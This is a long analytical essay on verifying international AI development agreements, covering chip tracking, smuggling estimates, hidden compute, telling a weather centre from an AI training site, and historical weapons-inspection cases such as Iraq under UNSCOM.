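In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect chips to be the more reliable target. They give four reasons. Improved methods of distributed training will let many data centres work together as one, so a large project will not need a large building. Secret data centres may be hard to detect. Chips are also closer than buildings to the activity that a treaty would restrict. Finally, the chip supply chain runs through a few companies and factories, which are much easier to watch than a whole country.

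In chip accounting, monitors first establish where the chips are, using owners' declarations, inspections and factory output. They then make sure the chips stay there, and register each new one as it leaves the factory. Any chip that the factories made but nobody can locate is a reason for suspicion.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rents out computing power, is an example of such a discrepancy. It has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some may have gone to China in breach of American export controls, but Epoch AI allows that possibly none did.

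Private researchers can do some of this work without any government's help. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three ways in which restricted chips probably reach China. The Chinese records suggest that even a government that refuses inspectors may publish useful evidence about its own purchases.

Such records are much better at showing that smuggling happens than at measuring it. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on reports of chips leaving legitimate channels and the other on reports of sales inside China. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumed that investigators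 and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of it.

A count of the chips inside a country also misses those that its companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. State B would need the customer records of foreign cloud companies, as well as the sales records of chip makers, to learn what State A can do.

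### Chips that report their location

If a chip could report its own position, monitors would not have to visit it. In one method, servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem. They also see an advantage in the method's imprecision, since it can reveal a chip's general location without revealing its exact address.

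*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses such methods as a way to enforce export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. This would usually be enough to show that a chip sold to one country was in another, but not to identify the building it was in. Nvidia plans location checks for cloud companies outside the United States, but as of 30 November it had not given a starting date.

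The American Congress may make something similar compulsory. In March 2026 a House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism to help detect illegal diversion. The mechanism could be electronic or consist of "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits should instead be random or come at very short notice. In November legislators were still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act.

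A buyer would accept monitoring to get the chips, as China's weather agency did to get its IBM computer. The arrangement gives the exporting country a great deal of influence and other countries very little. If State B makes no chips, it must ask the United States to share what it knows. State A can also avoid the conditions by buying elsewhere, though there are few other suppliers.

Some critics object to chip tracking on grounds of liberty and have called Plan A's version a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that people in the technology industry tend to describe ordinary regulation as if only a world dictatorship could enforce it. A register of expensive industrial equipment seems a modest demand. The criticism would be stronger if better algorithms made ordinary computers dangerous and governments extended the register to them.

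### People on the inside

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a huge secret biological weapons programme that violated a 1972 treaty the Soviet Union had signed. Western governments had long suspected such a programme but could not settle the question from photographs of laboratories and fermenters. Pasechnik could explain what the buildings were for. American and British experts then pressed for access, and in January 1991 they visited some of the sites with Soviet consent. His information reduced the need for inspections, but it also led to some.

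Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be similarly effective for AI, because employees can report on things satellites cannot photograph, such as what a model can do and how its developers trained it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources "more important" because, although it will make technical intelligence cheap, it will also flood the world with disinformation and may undermine the security of electronic communications. This conclusion suits the CIA, which recruits human sources, but the argument about disinformation is sound.

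Human sources can lie or misunderstand what they saw, and State A may imprison them. A project that uses AI systems in place of researchers would also have fewer employees who might talk. One participant in an online discussion of Plan A guessed that the chance of espionage exposing a secret project was over 70 per cent.

### How much could a government hide?

The most detailed estimates of hidden computing power were published with the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten, most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would lead to most of the rest.

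The project's figures measure different things, so the last column below converts them into chips, using the scenario's total of about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Hidden H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5 per cent of existing chips traceable | Both governments cooperate in the search | 3 million |
| 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of world AI computing diverted (80 per cent interval) | China starts a year before the deal, both sides act competently, and Washington gets no unambiguous evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
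| Median size of a secret project | Nobody has yet detected it | 1.5 million |
| Secret project in one branch of the scenario | Chosen for the story | About 500,000 |

The range depends heavily on the assumption that a government starts hiding chips one year before the deal. A government that started three years before, or that faced careless monitors, might well exceed it. Washington might also strongly suspect a diversion that still counts as undetected, because detection requires "unambiguous evidence."

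Actual smuggling gives some reason to doubt the lower figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 3 per cent of the world's stock of chips to China, more than twice the top of Plan A's range. The comparison is imperfect, because those smugglers did not face monitoring by both governments and many of the chips probably ended up in ordinary commercial data centres that China would have little reason to hide. But it suggests that the plan needs much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

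Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. Someone replying on the project's behalf thought it very likely that monitors would detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but was more confident about 2040, when the scenario assumes lie detectors and better verification tools. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a project of that size would draw 700 megawatts, as much as seven weather centres.

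### What a hidden project could do

At the speed assumed for the weather centre, 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about 83 minutes to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. In a year they could perform more than 6,000 times as many. A project that hid a quarter of one per cent of the world's chips could therefore train very large models, and under the institute's draft, failing to detect it would be a disaster.

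The AI Futures Project is less alarmed because it compares the secret project with the legal ones. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which gives the legal projects 200 times as much computing power as the secret one. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the untraced 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and gain a decisive advantage. It could still produce dangerous military or hacking tools in the meantime.

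One reader asked why the secret project would need over ten years for work that an unrestrained race would finish in about one, especially when Plan A would make all AI research public. The reply was that computing power drives progress, and that Plan A would raise capabilities mainly by adding chips, which can't leak to a secret project the way better algorithms can. Another critic pointed out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match at least 1.5 million human brains if a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Nobody knows how to make one chip do the work of one brain, but the critic asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering methods that the legal projects had agreed not to use.

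The plan's ten-year estimate holds only if governments succeed in slowing algorithmic progress. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that the institute's draft cites, then after five years 500,000 H100-equivalents could do work that would have taken about 120 million at the start.

Some participants in the discussion thought that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would not want to cheat on it. Others replied that even a frightened government could gain power from an AI somewhat stronger than the agreed limit.

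Outside monitoring also depends on some help from the states it watches. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible but requires "some participation from monitored countries", and Plan A needs auditors inside licensed data centres. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that until the tools for checking what chips are doing are ready, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would make the satellites more useful, because any large site still giving off heat would need an explanation.

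Astral Codex Ten warns that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, a few scattered supercomputers would be enough to cheat, so two governments that distrust each other could no longer rely on counting chips.

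## Telling a weather centre from an AI training site

The four views first disagree about whether State B can find out what a known building is for without going inside. If it usually can, inspectors would add little and there is no excuse for a raid. In the weather-centre case, the strongest outside evidence against State A is the building's electricity use, because leading weather services use only a small fraction of 100 megawatts.

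### What forecasters use

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), supported by 35 countries, produces some of the world's best forecasts in a former tobacco factory in Bologna. In *ECMWF's new data centre in Italy*, Dell'Acqua, Thomas and colleagues put the building's available power at 10 megawatts. The centre's main computer has four clusters. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists one of them at 1.2 megawatts, so all four need about 4.8 megawatts before cooling. TOP500 lists Belenos, the French weather service's machine, at less than 1.7 megawatts.

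A capacity of 100 megawatts is modest for an AI site. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with an average capacity of about 160 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246.

Weather centres and AI training sites also use different chips. According to Langlois (2026), in *Virtual Computer Hall tour*, ECMWF's computer has just over a million cores in ordinary processors (CPUs) and only 240 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. The CPUs would be far too slow to train a large model. At 40 per cent of their theoretical peak, the computer's four clusters would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and more than two centuries to perform 10^26. Lower-precision arithmetic might halve those times. Britain's Met Office also produces its forecasts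 on a CPU-based machine, which Microsoft runs.

The American weather agency, NOAA, has a total capacity of 49 petaflops (49 × 10^15 operations per second) for forecasting and research, according to its *Increased computing power will enable a significant upgrade to the ‘American’ forecast*. If State A has filled its building with H100s, it has roughly a hundred times as much capacity in the high-precision arithmetic that traditional weather models use.

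State A can reply that forecasters always want more computing power. A Met Office official said that what matters is "how much you can get", and in ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* the centre's director-general calls its next supercomputer "critical". State A could also say that the weather service shares the site with other users. The Bologna site was designed to house a general-purpose supercomputer and a nuclear physics institute's data centre alongside ECMWF. A weather centre ten times the size of Europe's best would be a strange purchase, and State B is entitled to ask about it, but State A's explanation could still be true.

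### One building, two jobs

The difference in chips is also shrinking. *Redefining Weather Forecasting Systems*, by Bianco, Kraushaar and colleagues, describes how the Swiss weather service, MeteoSwiss, moved its daily forecasts to GPUs on Alps, a national supercomputer. Forecasters are also adopting AI models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. These models run on the same chips as a chatbot, so a delivery of GPUs no longer contradicts State A's story.

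The number of chips might still distinguish a weather centre from an AI training site. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, an AI weather model it published in 2023, in about four weeks on 32 of Google's own AI chips. Once trained, the model can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Newer weather models may need far more chips, but State A would have to explain why it needs tens of thousands for work that others have done with dozens.

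Alps shows that one computer can forecast the weather and train AI at the same time. According to ISC High Performance, a supercomputing conference, it was running MeteoSwiss's forecasts on one group of GPUs while Swiss researchers used about 40 per cent of a larger group to train a language model. *Apertus* (2025), the paper on that model, puts the training at 6.74 × 10^24 operations, nearly seven times the draft treaty's limit. The Swiss did this openly and published the result, but a foreign observer who asked only whether Alps forecast the weather would have received a truthful answer that did not reveal the training.

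The training run would also fit in a real weather centre. The paper estimates that it would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips at 560 watts each, which comes to 2.3 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. ECMWF's building could supply that much. A building the size of a weather centre could therefore house a training run that violates the draft treaty, if it had the right chips.

### What 100 megawatts could train

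A larger building is better measured against a higher compute threshold, such as the one in California's SB 53. That law, in force since January 2026, places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It does not bind State A, but its threshold is a reasonable marker for the most advanced models.

The estimate that the weather centre could run 70,000 H100s allows 1.4 kilowatts for each, which is about right. Nvidia rates the chip itself at up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.45 kilowatts.

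At the speed already assumed for the site, 40 per cent of the H100's peak in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training, a run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds) comes to

70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26.

If State A keeps a fifth of the machine for forecasts, the rest can still perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, well above California's threshold of 10^26. State A could devote more than half of the machine to forecasts and still reach the threshold in that time. A service like ECMWF's would need about a tenth of the site's electricity.

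The figure of 40 per cent may be too high. The Swiss estimate, which allows for overheads, works out at only about 21 per cent of the peak. A less competent State A that achieved only that rate, with a fifth of the machine still making forecasts, would need 98 days instead of 90.

The choice of chips matters more. The figures for newer Nvidia chips come from Colossus 2. Those for Chinese chips come from a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) page puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The last three rows of the table assume that a site needs 1.4 watts in total at its peak for every watt of computing equipment, which is the default assumption in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for sites not owned by one of the largest cloud companies.

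| Chips in the 100-megawatt site | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days, whole machine | With a fifth kept for forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at 1.4 kW each | 70,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| H100s at 2 kW each | 49,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Newer Nvidia chips | 85,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Huawei chips | 34,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.85 × 10^26 |

Only the Huawei site with a forecasting service falls short of the threshold, which it would reach in about 106 days. All the figures could rise further if State A trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed and which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use.

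These are calculations of what State A could do with its machines, so they would be the same if State A were innocent.

### What shows from outside

Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation help analysts pick out an AI data centre, but they are little help in telling one from a weather centre. They show that a building is full of hot computers, not what the computers are doing. ECMWF's site in Bologna has all three, although its generators are indoors.

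| Question | Evidence available outside | Evidence that takes entry or records |
|---|---|---|
| How big is the site? | Cooling equipment, generators, substation | Number of chips, metered electricity use |
| Is it running? | Moving fans, water vapour, heat, parked cars | How busy the chips are |
| Does it forecast the weather? | Published forecasts, checked against the weather | Share of the machine that the forecasts use |
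| What chips does it have? | Sales and customs records, if State B can get them | The chips actually installed |
| Who uses it? | Company statements, former employees | Contracts, user accounts |
| Has it trained a large model? | A leak, or the release of the model | Job logs, network records, repeating some of the work |

State B can estimate a site's size fairly well. Epoch AI, whose map now covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, reckons that its estimates of the electricity supply for a site's computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at a power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

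Analysts can also tell when a building comes into use. They judged parts of the Huawei site to be operating from the coloured blurs that some cooling fans left in satellite images and, in one case, from cars parked outside. Heat could be another clue. FAS points to a thermal-imaging satellite launched in March 2026 that can pick out details 3.5 metres across, though FAS has not yet tested the method on data centres. It also notes that pictures taken before the roof goes on may reveal how many rows of racks the owner plans, so State B should look through old images as well as order new ones.

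None of this establishes what the computers are doing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that capacity differs from actual consumption and that a site may divide its machines among many users and tasks. Even when a site is well studied, its customer may not be publicly known. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a 221-megawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia whose chips are only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The best public evidence of the site's purpose is a statement from its operator, VNET, that the campus is meant for large language models, and State A's operator would make no such statement.

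Published forecasts are the best outside evidence in State A's favour. ECMWF generates about 400 terabytes of data a day and sends 100 of them, in up to four rounds, to hundreds of destinations. Half a million people use its data. A service like that is hard to fake for long, because users would soon notice that the forecasts were wrong. If State A has run a 100-megawatt weather centre for a year and no airline or farmer has received a forecast from it, State B has good reason to be suspicious.

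Good forecasts are weaker evidence of innocence than they used to be. A traditional forecast needs a large computer, so a good one is some evidence of what the computer has been doing. An AI forecast needs hardly any computing once the model exists, and State A could produce one on a single rack while using the rest of the building for something else. A busy forecasting service would also make it easy to smuggle out a trained model. The Swiss model's 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 140 gigabytes, which is roughly 0.14 per cent of what ECMWF sends out in a day.

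A steady load in the electricity records does not distinguish an AI training site from a weather centre, because it is normal at both. A training run continues day and night, and weather services run forecasts at set times but fill the gaps between them with research.

### The military complex near Beijing

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building an enormous military complex southwest of Beijing. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* summarises the report, which described about 100 cranes, closed hiking trails, and underground facilities joined by tunnels, but said no soldiers had been seen yet.

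Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex might hide a data centre for building artificial general intelligence. Webster argues that a military command centre would justify heavy security and let China plausibly deny the project. The site has room to expand, and a nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat.

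He also says there is "no public evidence" of large-scale AI computing there, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that China would try to conceal any such evidence, which is true but means that finding none cannot count against the theory. Cranes, tunnels and guards would also be expected at a bunker for generals, so they do not favour the AI explanation. Evidence of things a bunker does not need, such as cooling equipment for hundreds of megawatts or deliveries of chips, would favour it.

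One of his comparisons is also misleading. He compares the complex's 1,500 acres with a "~92 acre campus" that Meta is planning in Louisiana, but 92 acres, or about four million square feet, is the floor space Meta announced for the buildings. The land it announced covers about 2,250 acres, which is larger than the Beijing complex. Webster's suggestion can reasonably prompt an intelligence agency to look harder, but it doesn't justify demanding entry, let alone an attack.

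### The *Yinhe*, 1993

Governments with far better sources than Webster's have also been wrong. In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. These chemicals can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied the claim. American ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, and Gulf states refused to let it dock, so it waited at sea for about three weeks.

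China eventually agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials searched the cargo with advice from American experts. By 4 September they had established that neither chemical was on board. The US government declined to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

The accusation was at least easy to test, because it concerned two specific substances on one voyage of one ship, and the Americans had watched the ship closely enough that the crew was unlikely to have secretly unloaded anything. State B's suspicion is much vaguer. If State B instead claimed that State A had installed 70,000 AI chips, inspectors could check that almost as easily as a ship's cargo.

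### The al-Shifa factory, 1998

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. A night watchman died. The United States said the factory was connected to Osama bin Laden and to production of the nerve agent VX. Its main physical evidence was soil that an agent had collected near the plant. A laboratory had reportedly found EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX, in the soil.

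The factory was a major supplier of medicines in Sudan, though American officials at first told reporters that they knew of no commercial products from it. Tests that the owner later commissioned from an American chemist found no trace of EMPTA at the ruins. The United States had frozen the owner's bank accounts, and when he sued, it released the money instead of defending the freeze in court. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, which Washington opposed.

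Senior members of the Clinton administration continued to defend the strike. Their one sound argument was that a factory can make both real medicines and ingredients for chemical weapons, just as a computing site can both forecast rain and train AI. But many factories could do both, and to single out this one they relied on a soil sample whose results they did not publish in full. The missiles made the accusation much harder for anyone to check, and it remains unproven.

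### The Kumchang-ri tunnels, 1998–2000

Three days before the missiles hit Khartoum, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear site under a mountain. Satellites had photographed a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from the country's main nuclear centre. Analysts thought it might house a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, either of which would break a 1994 agreement with the United States. The suspicion had some basis, because North Korea had refused a special inspection in 1993.

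This time the United States negotiated. North Korea asked for $300 million to allow a visit. The United States refused to pay for access but promised help with a potato-growing project and supplied more food aid. In March 1999 North Korea agreed to admit American teams.

The first team visited in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished network of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site held neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a North Korean-type reactor. A second visit in May 2000 found nothing to change that conclusion. The visitors never established what the tunnels were for, and the State Department did not rule out some other nuclear use.

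Nine months passed between the newspaper report and the first visit to Kumchang-ri, but the delay did limited harm because nobody could have quickly reshaped the tunnels. State A could have removed the chips as well as the files from a computing centre in that time. The visitors to Kumchang-ri could also rule out a reactor from the dimensions of the tunnels. Inspectors could not rule out AI training in the same way, because a hall with enough power and cooling for 70,000 AI chips is suitable for training even if its owner uses it for something else.

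The three cases show that a confident accusation from a well-equipped intelligence service is not enough to establish a building's purpose. They do not show how often such accusations are wrong, because all three are known for having gone wrong. The Soviet biological weapons programme that Vladimir Pasechnik exposed, for example, was real.

### What would settle it

State B could prove its case without entering the site. A reliable insider might describe the training run, or State A might release a model too advanced to have been trained anywhere else. Sales records showing that State A bought 70,000 AI chips would prove only that it could train such a model, but they would disprove any claim that it had bought an ordinary CPU machine.

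State A has a harder time proving its innocence. The easiest case would be a building full of CPUs. Inspectors could count the machines, confirm that there were few AI chips among them and leave without seeing any forecasts or military secrets, because such a computer could not have trained a leading model in a human lifetime.

If inspectors found AI chips, they would have to account for everything the machine had been used for. If logs showed that a fifth of its work had produced forecasts, the operator would still have to explain the other four-fifths. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might check this. They would rerun some of the declared work, as under the draft treaty, on computers that both sides trust. They would also use instruments such as power meters to check that the declared work adds up to the total that the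 site's chips could have performed.

The paper identifies six largely independent ways to check a country's AI computing: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement. Baker and colleagues expect that owners can get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress, while the methods that rely on people need little preparation. For now, State B would learn most from the logs and from interviewing the engineers separately, since they would all have to give matching accounts of several months of work.

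Even a full inspection might not show what the computers did before the inspectors arrived. A chip keeps no lasting record of last month's calculations, and State A could have edited its logs. The IBM employee who checked China's weather computer visited every three months, about the length of the training run in the example, and had to trust that the logs were complete. State A could remove most of that doubt by sending tamper-proof records to a neutral party every day, starting before anyone accused it.

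## Iraq, where the right to refuse was removed, 1991–2003

Even if inspectors get into the weather centre, State A may have hidden what it does not want them to see. Iraq is the strongest test of whether a determined government can hide evidence from inspectors, because for twelve years it had no legal right to keep them out.

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. On 3 April the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles within 15 days, give them up, and accept "urgent, on-site inspection" at any place the inspectors named. The IAEA would handle the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would handle the rest. Until Iraq complied, other countries could not buy its oil.

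Iraq accepted three days later, since the alternative was more war. In August the Council went further. *Resolution 707 (1991)* demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to every area, record and vehicle the inspectors wanted to see, and told Iraq to stop moving or destroying evidence. Iraq no longer had a right to refuse inspections, but it could still use soldiers and locked gates to block or delay them.

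### The convoy, June 1991

Iraq at first told the IAEA that it had nothing to declare, then listed some nuclear material and buildings. The agency's first inspection, in May, mostly checked that list. An American analyst saw in satellite photographs that Iraqis had buried large objects beside the Tuwaitha nuclear centre before the inspectors arrived and were digging them up as they left. The analyst had seen the same odd shapes at another site.

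David Kay, an American IAEA official, went in with the second team. In Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), he said the US government would not let the team show the Iraqis the photographs, so the Iraqis could say they had no idea what the inspectors meant. He also said the IAEA insisted on giving Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of each visit, and that the Iraqis used the time to move the objects and opened one base only after emptying it.

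On 28 June Kay told the Iraqi escorts only that the team would be driving "toward" a base it had already visited. On the way, Kay's driver made a sudden U-turn and reached the gate of a different base, at Falluja, before the escorts could. The commander refused to let the team in but allowed three inspectors to climb a water tower. Ninety seconds after they began filming, they saw dust rise behind the base, where lorries were leaving by an exit that the satellite analysts had missed. Other inspectors drove round and photographed the convoy of more than 85 vehicles while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. The vehicles were carrying calutrons, large magnetic devices for enriching uranium.

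Iraq's UN ambassador complained that some inspectors were behaving "as if they are a colonial power", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991). But Iraq could not easily explain away the photographs. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that Iraq admitted to a substantial secret enrichment programme on 7 July. Inspectors later had the equipment destroyed. Kay learned that Iraq had chosen calutrons partly because the United States had abandoned them in the 1940s, so nobody would be looking for them. In the same way, State A could train on slower chips that monitors had stopped counting.

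### The car park, September 1991

Early on 23 September, a nuclear team led by Kay entered a building in Baghdad at short notice and found records of a weapons programme. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back. When the team found a second set and refused to surrender it, guards trapped the 44 inspectors in a car park for four days. The inspectors slept on the documents so no one could take them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* (1991).

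The president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action, and Iraq let the team leave after the two sides agreed to make an inventory. The inspectors kept 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991). The papers gave the first proof that Iraq had researched triggers for nuclear weapons, and they pointed to its foreign suppliers.

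### The Agriculture Ministry, July 1992

On 5 July 1992 Iraq barred an UNSCOM team from its Agriculture Ministry. UNSCOM said it had reliable information that the building held archives on banned weapons. Iraq's official news agency replied that the ceasefire resolution "did not authorize inspection of government departments handling well-known civilian matters", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors in Standoff at Iraq Ministry* (1992). State A could make the same objection to an inspection of its weather service.

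Iraq was wrong about the law, because Resolution 687 had no exception for civilian departments, and the Council's president had stated the previous September that UNSCOM alone decided which sites and documents were subject to inspection. But the inspectors could not force their way in. They watched the building for 17 days, then left because they feared violence. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered to admit experts from "impartial countries" instead.

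The settlement of 26 July came close to that offer. Under the terms reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-Iraq Accord Ends Threat of Allied Strike* (1992), six inspectors from Germany, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Russia would enter and select documents for a second group, apparently including two Americans, to read elsewhere. Nobody would enter the minister's private office, because Iraq said entry would be degrading and violate its sovereignty.

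The new team found no evidence directly related to banned weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty* (1992), the team's German leader said relevant material might have been removed from the building beforehand, while the Iraqi press celebrated a victory. Because the search came after a three-week delay, it could not establish whether the building had held such material.

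### The presidential sites, 1997–1998

In late 1997 Iraq tried to exclude American inspectors, then declared its "presidential and sovereign" sites closed. The following February, UN surveyors measured eight presidential sites covering 31.5 square kilometres, with about 1,058 structures, according to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Head of Technical Team's Mission* (1998). The structures included offices, warehouses and garages as well as palaces.

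The United States and its allies sent 20 warships and 400 combat aircraft to the Gulf area. Russia and China opposed an attack. Diamond and Leklem's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* reports that the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, signed an agreement with Aziz in Baghdad on 23 February, possibly only days before the bombing would have started. Iraq again promised unrestricted access, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate concerns" about security, sovereignty and dignity. The detailed rules in Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* required at least two senior diplomats to accompany each team to the presidential sites as observers, but still let the inspectors choose the date.

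About 70 inspectors and 20 diplomats toured the sites between 26 March and 2 April. They looked briefly into about 1,000 buildings, most of which were nearly empty. Outside Baghdad they found no documents or computers. Iraq said it had cleared the sites because it expected to be bombed. That was plausible, but Iraq had also had more than a month to prepare for the inspection.

Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* contains two reports on the visits. Jayantha Dhanapala, the UN official who led the diplomats, called relations correct and professional, and noted that Iraqi officials were often ready to break down steel doors when they could not find the keys. Charles Duelfer, the American who led the experts, complained that Iraqi minders often outnumbered inspectors five to one and that some diplomats had taken Iraq's side in arguments. He also warned that having to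 bring diplomats to every building would make surprise visits difficult. The most important disagreement, over how long visits could continue, remained unresolved because Iraq insisted it had agreed to them only for a limited period.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections, accusing UNSCOM of serving American interests. UNSCOM's inspectors left for good in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

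### What gave the programmes away

Inspectors found evidence on the surprise visits of 1991 but almost none on the negotiated visits of 1992 and 1998. Surprise was probably not the only reason. Kay thought inspectors had nearly all the important nuclear information by mid-1992, so there may have been little left to find. But the convoy shows that surprise can help even when the host refuses entry, because it forced the Iraqis to move the equipment in daylight while inspectors watched.

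Surprise inspections did not expose Iraq's biological weapons programme, which took four years to uncover. The main factory, Al Hakam, was remote and well guarded, and Iraq said it made animal feed. Inspectors visited in 1991 but could not disprove this, because the same equipment could make either feed or weapons.

UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme through import records. It learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, in a single year. Iraq said the medium was for its hospitals, but they used a few hundred kilograms a year at most. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, and inspectors supervised the plant's destruction the following year.

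Purchase records were useful in nuclear work too. In the Kay and Sutterlin interview, Kay recalled that Iraqi officials admitted to owning whatever amount they thought the inspectors already knew about. An inspector who had a different figure from a supplier could then confront them with it. Companies usually refused to help until their own governments told them to.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq hurriedly blamed Kamel for the concealment and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. It also admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. Kamel told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, but this claim received much less attention.

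Scientists also revealed information without defecting. Late one night Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the nuclear programme, told inspectors that Iraq could have built a bomb if it had wanted to, and explained how. Kay thought that only someone who had done the work could have known the details, and that Jafar wanted the inspectors to appreciate how good he was. Iraq later made its scientists speak Arabic through official translators.

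Samples were sometimes harder to interpret. In June 1998 an American laboratory reported traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads. Iraq denied ever loading VX into a warhead, and French and Swiss laboratories that tested other fragments did not confirm the American result.

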